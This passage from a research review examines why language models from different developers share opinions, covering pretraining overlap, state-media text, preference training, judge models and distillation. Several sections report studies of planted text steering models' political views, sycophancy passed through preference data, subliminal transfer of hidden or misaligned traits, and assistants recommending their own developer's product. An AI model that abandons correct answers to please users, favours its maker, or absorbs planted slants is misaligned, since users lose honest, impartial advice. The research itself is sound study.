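the number of strings they share divided by the number that occur in either. The program estimates J and treats pages that score above 0.8 as copies.

Removing the copies cut the Arabic text from 301 billion tokens to 178 billion. About 30% of the remaining text came from pages that at least two corpora included. The share was 33% for Turkish and 36% for Hindi.

The ArabicWeb24 corpus kept 94% of its pages in this process, while HPLT 2.0 kept only 53%. Alrashed and Orabona conclude that the makers of ArabicWeb24 had kept good pages that other filters remove. But the program keeps the first copy of each page it processes, so a corpus processed early will lose few pages even if the other corpora contain the same ones.

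Other comparisons give very different results. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), half of the unique documents in the RedPajama corpus come from Google's C4. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a collection of German academic web pages and reports that about nine in ten of its documents had no near-copy in broader German corpora. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) examines seven public corpora that all derive from Common Crawl. Their filters differ enough that it was possible to tell fairly reliably which corpus a passage came from.

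Models from two developers can learn the same slant from different pages. Suppose 10,000 web pages discuss a company, 7,000 of them critically, and two developers each collect a random half, with no page in common. Each half will be 70% critical, give or take about one percentage point. But if only 20 pages discuss the company, 14 of them critically, one developer could easily get eight critical pages out of ten and the other only six.

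Shared text should therefore produce the most agreement about famous names. Real filters are not random, and a developer who removes tabloids will change what a model learns about a celebrity more than what it learns about a chemicals company. But the example shows why the overlap between corpora is a poor measure of how much two models have learned in common.

### How often a name occurs

The simplest thing a model could learn about a name is how often it comes up. Researchers can test this with the OLMo models because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the whole training corpus. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted names in the corpus's 7.4 trillion tokens.

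The researchers drew 5,000 names each of people, places, organizations, works of art and products from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. For each type, they kept the 200 names that occur most often in the corpus and the 200 that occur least often, for a total of 2,000. They then asked two OLMo assistants, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, how popular each one was.

One method asked for a score from 0 to 1,000. The other asked which of two names was more popular, and turned the answers into a score s for each name with the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the probability that name x beats name y is

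P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(y) − s(x))).

The table gives the rank correlations of these scores, and of each name's Wikipedia page views, with the counts in the corpus, averaged over the five types.

| Measure of popularity | All names | Least frequent | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B model, direct score | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7B model, pairs | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
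| 32B model, direct score | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B model, pairs | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The larger model's correlation of 0.795 is high largely because of which names the researchers chose. They dropped the 4,600 names in the middle of each type, so three quarters of the variance in the ranks lies between the frequent group and the rare one. A model that could only tell the two groups apart, and ordered the names within each at random, would already score 0.75. The correlations within the groups, 0.51 and 0.31, better show how finely the model's judgements follow the counts, though they probably understate the link a little because names within a group differ less in frequency.

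Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow the corpus more closely than they follow real-world popularity. The correlations don't quite show this, because they all involve the corpus counts and none compares the models' judgements directly with the Wikipedia page views. A model could also learn that a singer is popular from a single sentence about sold-out stadiums, rather than from how often the name appears.

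Names that are mentioned often can score high or low. Donald Trump and Google must both be among the most frequently mentioned names in the entity-swap audit, yet Trump has the lowest score of all the politicians and Google the highest of all the companies. The same audit suggests that being well known can both help and hurt a company's ratings. Elbouanani and colleagues found that the models rated companies listed on a stock exchange higher on quality than private and state-owned ones, but were also more likely to flag violations in sentences about them. They suggest that the models' ratings conflate visibility with scrutiny, since the press covers both the products and the scandals of listed companies more closely.

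### Which words appear near a name

The words around a name may create an opinion even if the name's frequency alone doesn't. Khan and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea on their rankings of news outlets. In ten public corpora, they counted the documents that contain both an outlet's name and "journalistic standards", a phrase from the question they asked the models.

The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News appears with the phrase in more documents than CNN or the BBC, but it ranks low and they rank high.

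This rules out only a crude mechanism, because a document that accuses Fox News of violating journalistic standards counts as much as one that praises the BBC for upholding them. A better test would separate praise from criticism and include the many articles that show what an outlet is like without using the phrase. The public corpora are also only stand-ins for the secret ones that developers used to train the twelve models, although Khan and colleagues assume the two overlap heavily.

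*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) instead compared models trained on different corpora. Models of three designs (GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral) completed passages about ethnic groups. Wikipedia's text about Asian Americans is notably positive, and models trained on general text mostly kept or amplified that tone. Models trained on the researchers' own medical corpus wrote more neutrally about ethnic groups. The choice of corpus thus affected how the models wrote about people, but the corpora differ in too many ways to tell which texts were responsible.

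### Text scripted by the Chinese state

To show that particular pages cause an opinion, researchers have to add or remove those pages and train the model again. Waight, Yang and colleagues did this in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), using news that the Chinese government had written or selected.

Researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes approved content. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus derived from Common Crawl, for long runs of the same words. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

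The share was much higher among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, between 3% and 24% depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites copy the articles. A developer who blocked official Chinese news sites would therefore fail to remove most of this text.

Commercial models seem to have learned from the state's articles too. The researchers picked 20-word phrases typical of those articles and gave several widely used models the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. A model is unlikely to produce the right ten words in a row unless they were in its training data.

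For the experiment, the researchers gave Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model extra pretraining. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and another on a random sample of other Chinese web pages. Each version then went through the same standard post-training in English. The researchers asked each one about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared the answers with those of the model without the extra pretraining.

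After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Training on unscripted news or ordinary web pages also made its answers more favourable, but less so. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news called it a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

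The matched news covers the same topics on the same dates, so the difference between the two versions must come from how the scripted articles describe events, not from which events they cover. The effect persisted after post-training and spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

The size of the effect in a commercial model is much less certain. Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text, which probably made it easy to influence. It was also trained on the extra articles at the end of pretraining, and the same articles scattered among trillions of other tokens could have a weaker effect.

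Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the effect in commercial models by comparing answers in different languages. On the study's companion website, they report that nine annotators, who did not know the original language of the answers, judged the Chinese answer about China's leaders and institutions more favourable in 75.3% of cases. They then compared answers about 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude described the government more favourably in the country's own language.

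These language differences could have other causes. For example, people who write in Chinese may think better of China's government regardless of what the state publishes. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies could be explained in other ways, but argue that state influence best explains all of them together. The entity-swap audit fits that explanation less well, since Chinese names scored slightly lower in Chinese than in English, but its task was much narrower.

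This study comes closer than any other study of training data to explaining why models from different developers share an opinion. The articles are in a public corpus, several commercial models can reproduce parts of them, and training a model on them changes its judgement. The same probably applies to countries other than China, since *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries in pretraining corpora. Governments and companies could also plant such text on purpose.

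But the experiment changed only one developer's model, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement between developers' models such text explains. To find out, researchers would have to train two different models with and without the same pages and check whether they agree less when the pages are removed. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a suitable procedure, in which researchers find the pretraining documents that mention a chosen subject, rewrite them, and repeat that part of the training. The paper uses this procedure to study how models learn facts, not opinions.

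### Bias before post-training

Testing base models is an easier way to study the role of pretraining. The entity-swap audit includes four, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3. They favour the same kinds of politicians, countries and companies as the assistants do. The American and Chinese models therefore shared the same general leanings before their developers turned them into assistants.

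This is the best evidence that pretraining produces much of the shared direction. It doesn't show that web pages are the cause, since pretraining also includes books, code and other material. It also doesn't rule out correct judgement as a cause where a name's reputation is deserved.

Elbouanani and colleagues also report that post-training weakens the bias, but their figures for this are doubtful. They give the average size of the bias as 0.432 in base models and 0.346 in assistants. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the same two numbers for how much the bias varies between languages. Both look too large to be average sizes, because the other averages in the paper run from about 0.07 to 0.22. They may have been put in the wrong sentence.

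The charts support a reduction in bias after post-training at least for Qwen3, whose two base models are clearly further from neutral than the matching assistants. Even if the printed figures are correct, the effect is negligible by the paper's own standard (d = 0.086). The audit is therefore more reliable evidence for the direction of the bias in base models than for how much post-training weakens it.

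### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by experiment. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo (7 billion parameters) and Google's T5 (11 billion), each on its usual set of example answers and on the other model's set. They ran each combination three times with different random settings.

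The study scores 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds plausible, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. After their usual fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 on one test of this bias and T5 scored +0.50. After the models' fine-tuning datasets were swapped, most versions were still biased in the same direction as their pretrained model.

The researchers treated each model's scores on all the biases as a point in space and measured the distances between the points. Two versions of different pretrained models were on average 12% further apart than two versions of the same one. When they grouped the versions by fine-tuning data instead, the gap was 4%, and with random groups it was 1%. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

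Pretraining therefore mattered more than fine-tuning in this test, but a gap of 12% leaves a good deal of overlap. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well. The researchers also used a lightweight form of fine-tuning on both models, which may change a model less than full fine-tuning would, and they didn't test preference training.

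The experiment shows that pretraining explains more of the differences between these models than fine-tuning does, but it provides little evidence about where their common biases come from. Comparing distances has the same limitation as centring scores, because a strong bias shared by OLMo and T5 would add nothing to the distance between them. The fact that models with different pretraining ended up with different biases is therefore little evidence against shared web text as a cause of agreement.

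It is also uncertain whether the results carry over to opinions about named people and organizations. Khan and colleagues contrast the findings on cognitive biases with their own finding that two Llama assistants from the same base model preferred different news outlets. A preference for one newspaper may well be easier to change than a general habit of reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that what a model learns about a subject in pretraining can survive later stages of training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues, who added documents to pretraining that described AI systems as well behaved or badly behaved. The models then behaved as the documents described, even after post-training. The experiment tested how models act, not how they judge others, but its result is consistent with the lasting effect of the Chinese news.

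### Invented people and machine-written text

Models that share much of their training text can still develop different habits. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to make up experts and looked at the names, using 30 prompts for each kind of request. The table shows the highest rates they report for each family.

| Family | Most common invented expert | Highest rate | Usual partner | Highest rate as a pair |
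|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez | 67% | Marcus Chen | 23% |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne | 93% | Lena Petrova | 37% |
| GPT | Elara Voss | 23% | None | – |

By contrast, when researchers asked GPT, Claude and Llama for the greatest computer scientist, nearly every answer mentioned Alan Turing. The web contains a clear answer to that question but no standard name for an imaginary volcano expert. Where the shared text doesn't favour one answer, small differences in training may be enough to make models answer differently. The names also change over time. The name Elena Vasquez fell from about two thirds of the answers in one Claude version of May 2025 to a tenth or less in the newest versions tested.

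People now publish a lot of text that contains these names. Brzozowski and Chung found the invented experts on the staff pages of fake institutes, in customer reviews and in novels on Amazon. They also searched Zenodo, a research archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, for two journals that don't exist, and found 1,655 fake papers. Uploaders had registered 991 of them in March 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the researchers had searched by journal and not by name.

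Any developer's crawler can collect these pages, so patterns in one model's writing could enter another's pretraining data. The study doesn't show that this has happened, but it does describe a more direct route. Brzozowski and colleagues had earlier examined models fine-tuned on text written by Claude. The name Elena Rodriguez, which Claude had once used often, appeared in the output of models trained on five unrelated subjects.

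An opinion could spread in the same way as an invented name, but unlike the name, it could harm a real company. If Claude tends to favour one brand and thousands of people publish product comparisons that it wrote, other developers may train their models on those comparisons. Quality filters and deduplication would remove some of them, but probably not those that read like ordinary articles.

Machine-written text also makes it harder to tell where an opinion began. A preference that one developer introduced in post-training could reach the web through its assistant's answers and then enter another developer's base model. Researchers testing that base model would attribute the preference to pretraining, although it began in the first developer's post-training.

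## What later training adds

Meta's and Alibaba's base models already lean the same way about politicians, countries and companies, so post-training might do little more than preserve those leanings. For products, later training can change which brand models agree on. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. When asked to name an example, the models largely agree on one brand. In 26 categories, they converge on a different brand when asked to recommend one. In the open models whose training Parikh could follow stage by stage, this change came mainly from preference training.

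### From naming to recommending

The categories run from soda to cloud providers. For each one, Parikh asked every model to name a brand, choose one and recommend one, requiring a single name each time. In a fourth, two-turn version, Parikh asked for a recommendation without limiting the number of brands, and then asked, "Which one would you pick?"

| Question | Answers that kept the brand the model itself usually names | Categories, out of 42, where the models' most common brand changed |
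|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% | – |
| Choose a brand | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend a brand | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend brands, then pick one | 31% | 26 |

Models named market leaders, but when they had to pick, they chose Brooks instead of Nike, Firefox instead of Chrome, DuckDuckGo instead of Google, Singapore Airlines instead of Delta, Signal instead of WhatsApp and Aldi instead of Walmart. Most of their picks are smaller brands with a specialist following, though a few are premium brands, such as Hermès, which they chose instead of Chanel.

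The models' answers changed together. The most common brand made up 76% of the answers when models named one, and still made up 60% to 69% for the other questions. Parikh also found that, for each of the twelve developers with at least three models in the study, the most common brand changed in 55% to 74% of the categories.

Models usually include the market leader in their recommendations, even when they pick another brand. A model asked for a single pair of shoes, for example, will probably name Brooks, but its full list will include Nike. In the two-turn version, the brand that a model usually names was on its list of recommendations 83% of the time. When it was on the list, it came first in 60% of cases, but the model picked it in only 37%, not much more than the 30% expected from a random draw. This may help explain why Rienecker and colleagues, who counted the top five brands in each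 answer, mostly found market leaders such as Nike, Tesla and Marriott.

AI assistants are an exception to the agreement. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, while other developers' models did so in 15%, which fits the self-preference found in other studies. This preference did not extend to other products, since Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other developers' models did.

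The recommendations seem to come from training rather than from current reviews. Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search and repeated the two-turn question in all 42 categories. The model never searched, and it moved away from the usual brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the other models do. This was a spot check of one assistant, and others may search more.

### Three training pipelines

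Most companies publish only the finished model. The Allen Institute for AI also releases a copy after each stage of training for OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B. It built Tulu 3 8B on Meta's Llama 3.1. All three models go through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that a program can check.

Pretraining already links some brands to fame and others to advice. A base model can't respond to a request for advice, so Parikh had the base models complete sentences. Tulu's base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. In 16 categories, models recommend a different brand from the one they name. Each base model favoured the recommended brand more in at least seven of these categories when the sentence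 was worded as advice, and less in at most one.

To compare the training stages, Parikh gave the model from each stage the same list of three brands, began its reply with "I'd pick" and recorded the probability of each brand. The list appeared in both orders because base models favour whatever comes first. Parikh then calculated how often each model would pick the brand that assistants recommend over the one they name.

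Supervised fine-tuning left this share close to its value in the base model. Preference training then raised it by 11 percentage points in Tulu, 16 in the larger OLMo model and 24 in the smaller one, with 90% intervals that all exclude zero. Reinforcement learning changed it little after that.

The models can't have learned these picks from examples, because the preference data contains almost none. Parikh searched OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs of answers for prompts asking for advice in the 26 categories. The brand that assistants pick appeared in the better-rated answer in three pairs and in the worse-rated answer in one. The search would have missed indirect associations, such as praise for small breweries in general.

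The same stage also changed answers unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% as a base model, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after preference training. The probability of ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

The more plausible explanation is that the web text links Firefox and Brooks to advice, and preference training makes the model answer more like an adviser. There is less support for the idea that preference training teaches models to avoid obvious answers. It did tend to raise the brands that were less obvious to the base model, but the correlations were weak, between −0.14 and −0.23. In the 16 categories where assistants stay with the market leader, the leader's share of recommendations didn't fall. The models also didn't simply move to their second choice, which assistants pick in only two or three of the 26 categories.

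The timing of the shift varies more than the main result suggests. Parikh also had OLMo 3 7B write out its picks from lists it had produced earlier. The brand that assistants prefer got 34% of the picks after supervised fine-tuning, 36% after preference training and 42% after reinforcement learning, so a user would have noticed little change until the last stage. The underlying probability, however, had jumped from 37% to 51% at preference training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, direct recommendations had already shifted during supervised fine-tuning.

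All three pipelines also come from one institute and share much of their recipe. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning moved in the same direction, from 58% to 79%, though only its base and final models are public. The questions were short and included no details about the buyer. A runner who mentions wide feet and a small budget might get different advice, and that advice might vary more between models from different developers.

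### Where variety disappears

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found that the main change happened earlier in the same pipelines. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, they asked OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the answers to each question were. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages made them only slightly more so.

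To find out whether fine-tuning creates this sameness or reveals it, the researchers trained Llama 3.1's base model on about 1,000 examples. Thirty were metaphors, none about the five topics in the test. For most of those topics, one image was still clearly the most common in the model's metaphors, such as a river for time. The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors. When the added metaphor compared the topic to food, as in "time is a sandwich", the model did not start using that comparison.

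Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their data suggest a weaker conclusion, since the model learned an implausible metaphor for time after training on five to seven copies of it. A commercial fine-tuning set could easily praise the same company more than seven times.

They also tested base models from three developers directly. They began each text with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant might, and asked for a metaphor. The table shows each model's most common image.

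| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | OLMo 3 7B (Allen Institute) | Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Shadow (51%) | Shadow (30%) | Shadow (37%) |
| Language | Bridge (21%) | Bridge (56%) | Bridge (43%) |
| Time | River (87%) | Thief (85%) | Thief (76%) |
| Hope | Light (33%) | Candle (29%) | Lighthouse (34%) |
| Nostalgia | Time machine (30%) | Blanket (31%) | Ghost (16%) |

All three models have the same favourite for doubt and for language, and two share a favourite for time. For nostalgia, each model has a different favourite. The models had no assistant training in common, so the agreement must come from pretraining, though developers increasingly include assistant-like text in that stage.

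Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) show in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the loss of variety in a model's answers depends as much on the training data as on the training stage. They compared versions of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks, such as writing summaries, solving problems and answering contested questions. The version trained to reason step by step learned from the answers of only two models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Its answers lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning and little afterwards.

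The ordinary assistant started from the fine-tuned reasoning version and learned from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. The broader data restored some of the lost variety, but the assistant's variety was still 38% below the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, and it fell another 23 points in preference training. Versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, although they were much worse at many tasks. Learning from other models' answers seems to reduce variety more than reinforcement learning does.

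Two models could each give the same answer every time and still disagree with each other. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured agreement between models directly, by asking 105 of them 96 questions such as "Name a tree". Oak made up 95% of the answers to that question. For 28 of the 96 questions, a single answer made up at least 80% of the answers. When models could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

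People agree with each other much less than the models do. In 20 categories for which psychologists had collected people's first responses, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average and 36% of the people's. The people were American students in about 2004, so they were not a very diverse group.

The score for each model is the average surprisal of its answers. For an answer that the other models gave c times among their N answers, the surprisal in bits is

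s = −log₂[(c + 1) / (N + V)],

where V is the number of different answers to the question. Each additional bit means that the answer is half as common among the other models. American models from the leading developers averaged 1.54 bits and Chinese models 1.59, so neither group stood apart. Models that volunteers had tuned to have a particular personality averaged 2.50. Much of their distinctiveness came from random variation, and disappeared when they had to give their most probable answer.

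The next table shows how often each stage of the same three pipelines gave the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tulu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 25% | 5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| After preference training | 58% | 43% | 19% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 42% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning makes the largest difference here, but partly because it teaches the models to answer questions. When Parikh had the base models rank about six popular answers by probability, they put the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning didn't raise that share.

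The base models don't seem to choose answers by word frequency. In just 14 of the 96 categories, the most common answer was also the one that appears most often in written English. "Potato" appears more often than "carrot", for example, but only 4 of 828 answers about vegetables were "potato".

These studies measure different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. Supervised fine-tuning makes a model give its most common answer more consistently, and that answer often dates from pretraining. Preference training changes which brand the model tends to recommend, and this effect matters more to someone choosing between suppliers.

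### Judge models as a common source

If preference data contains almost no brands, something else must lead models from different developers to favor the same ones. Parikh suspects the cause is the judge models used to pick the better answers.

The three pipelines use a method called direct preference optimization. For each pair of answers, with y⁺ as the better one and y⁻ as the worse one, it minimizes

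−ln σ( β · [ ln(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π₀ is that probability before preference training began, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the better answer becomes twice as likely and the worse answer becomes half as likely, the expression in square brackets is ln 2 + ln 2 = 1.39. If both become twice as likely, it is zero. The model therefore learns only from the differences between the two answers, and whoever writes or ranks the answers determines those differences.

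For Tulu 3, a pool of 22 models wrote the answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated them, and the top-rated answer was used as the better one in each pair. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of open models. For most of the rest, the institute took the better answer from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the worse one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, without using a judge. Models from OpenAI and Alibaba thus influenced which answers the Allen Institute's models were trained to prefer. If other developers use the same few judges, their models could acquire similar preferences even if they were trained on entirely different web pages.

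Parikh tested this idea on Tulu, using categories where GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the one Tulu's base model favours. Preference training moved Tulu towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 percentage points (90% interval 2 to 14). The test used the current release of GPT-4o, not the 2024 version that had rated the data.

This is only weak evidence that GPT-4o was the source. GPT-4o probably has the same preferences as other assistants, so anything that moved Tulu towards those preferences would also have moved it towards the brands GPT-4o favours. A similar test on the OLMo models, with Qwen3 32B as the teacher, found no reliable shift (−4 and +3 points). A better experiment would have two judges that favour different brands rate the same answers, then train a separate model on each set of ratings.

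Research on sycophancy, the habit of giving up a correct answer when the user objects, provides better evidence that preferences can pass through apparently neutral pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that they could answer, then told the models their answers were wrong. OLMo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. The researchers found no training pair in which the preferred answer was to give in to a mistaken user.

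The difference between the teachers explains most of this. Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. A student model trained only on pairs of their answers gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between their rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate. The student had learned how the two teachers differ, including in behaviour that did not appear in the training answers.

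The same study gives a reason to doubt that judges are the main route. Training on only the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged produced less than half the effect of the full data. When a judge picks from answers by many models, the data mixes their habits and no single model dominates. For sycophancy, the models that wrote the answers mattered more than the one that ranked them. Blank and colleagues trained separate models on the judged and unjudged halves of the data. Using the same split to study brand recommendations would show which half changes them.

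Ranking alone can pass on a trait, though. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a method that selects pairs from existing preference data by how well they match a hidden instruction. Models trained on these pairs became sycophantic or misaligned, even when a different model had selected them. An ordinary judge would presumably pass on its preferences more weakly, because it rates answers for general quality rather than selecting for one trait.

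### Learning from another model's output

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the simplest case, the student copies opinions that are visible in the teacher's text. If the teacher's answers keep recommending Brooks, the student's will too. Models from two developers who use the same teacher will therefore share some opinions. OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, for example, includes answers from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI models.

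Students can also pick up preferences that the text doesn't mention, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher a favourite animal, had it write text, and removed all references to the animal. A student trained on this text came to favour the same animal. In a typical experiment, the text is just lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between independently initialized models, which suggested that teacher and student had to start from the same random weights.

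If so, subliminal learning could hardly explain agreement between models from different developers. Tang and colleagues tested this with small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They compared students trained on numbers written by a biased teacher with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased one. The table shows how many students favoured the biased teacher's preferred animal more than any control did, and the typical size of the effect in those students.

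| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting values, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting values and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting values and web corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
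| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences can pass between unrelated models, but the effect is far weaker than between related ones. The medians overstate it because they exclude students that showed no detectable effect. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models also required training the student for so long that its general language ability suffered.

Transfer was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token rather than from finished text. With this method, a favourite animal passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Developers can get these probabilities from any open-weight model with a compatible vocabulary, but vendors of closed models seldom reveal them all.

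Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on (an adapter) instead of the whole model. The effect was strongest with adapters of a particular size, disappeared when they trained the whole model, and never appeared in Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues, however, did find transfer after training a whole Pythia model.

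The effect also depended on the instructions. Nief and colleagues told a student model that it was ChatGPT while training it to continue number lists. With the same instruction, 98% of its answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite. When it was told it was Qwen, only 1% did.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether training could pass on a skill rather than a preference. A Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated questions. Training another copy of the same Qwen model on these answers improved its letter counting by 16.8 percentage points. A Nemotron model trained on the teacher's answers scored 9.5% at letter counting, compared with 9.3% for its control.

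However, number lists do not represent the text that developers exchange well. According to Hu and colleagues, recent work shows that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects, as ordinary fine-tuning data does. They also cite evidence that subliminal learning can change a model's sentiment towards political figures. A model trained on another developer's output may therefore pick up an opinion of a politician even if every mention of that politician has been removed. Even so, visible opinions probably account for most of what one developer's model learns from another's, because copying them works for any pair of models and any training method.

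### How far shared text can explain agreement

Khan and colleagues compared two assistants built on the same Llama base model, one from Meta and one from DeepSeek, and found that they differ in how strongly they prefer some sources to others, although they could still rank the sources in a similar order. This difference suggests that shared pretraining text doesn't fully explain the assistants' opinions.

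Parikh's census allows a second comparison, between DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2. Both descend from the same base, but V3.2 had more training, without a new pretraining run. Their most common answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories. Some of that difference reflects greater randomness in V3.2. When both models give their most probable answer, they differ less but still don't fully agree.

For simple associations, though, shared text may well be the main cause of agreement, with later training mostly making that agreement more visible. Even before they are trained as assistants, base models from different developers favour the same groups of politicians, countries and companies, and some of the same metaphors. OLMo's and Tulu's base models also usually rank the most popular one-word answer first.

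Pretraining explains recommendations much less fully. It links Firefox to advice, but in the three open pipelines the models became considerably more likely to pick such brands after preference training. The 102 assistants then shifted together away from the market leader in most categories. Similar judges, similar teachers or a similar idea of a good answer could each have caused this shared shift, and the evidence doesn't yet distinguish between them.

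Opinions about borrowers or politicians could follow either pattern. Nobody seems to have traced them through every stage of post-training, as Parikh did for brands. Rating a company from a sentence about its accounts is closer to a simple association, while advising a bank whether to lend is closer to a recommendation. A developer that wanted its model to give independent advice would probably have to change both the web pages and the other models that it learns from.

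## How many independent opinions a panel of developers provides

A bank that doubts one model's rating of a borrower can ask models from several other developers and average their answers. How much this helps depends on how closely the models' errors are related.

### Averaging ratings

Suppose that n models rate the same companies. Each model's errors average zero and have variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The error of the average rating then has variance

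(1/n²) · [n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] = s² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The first term in the brackets adds up the models' own variances, and the second adds up the covariances between them. With independent errors, m models would bring the variance down to s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Models asked | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
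| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r. At a correlation of 0.6, no number of models is worth two independent ones.

Correlation between models also makes their average look more precise than it is. A user who gets five similar ratings may infer a small error from the small spread, but the spread reflects only the part of the errors that the models don't share. The expected sample variance of the ratings is s²(1 − r). At r = 0.6, someone who uses the spread to estimate the variance of the five-model average will get 0.08s² on average, when the actual variance is 0.68s².

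Nobody seems to have published r for different developers' opinions about named parties. The data from the entity-swap audit could supply it.

So far, the errors average zero. If all the models also share a bias b, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + s² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

Adding models shrinks the second term but does not change b². Suppose every model rates a group of companies one point too low, with s = 1 and r = 0.3. The expected squared error is 2.0 for one model, 1.5 for three and 1.4 for ten, and it never falls below 1.3.

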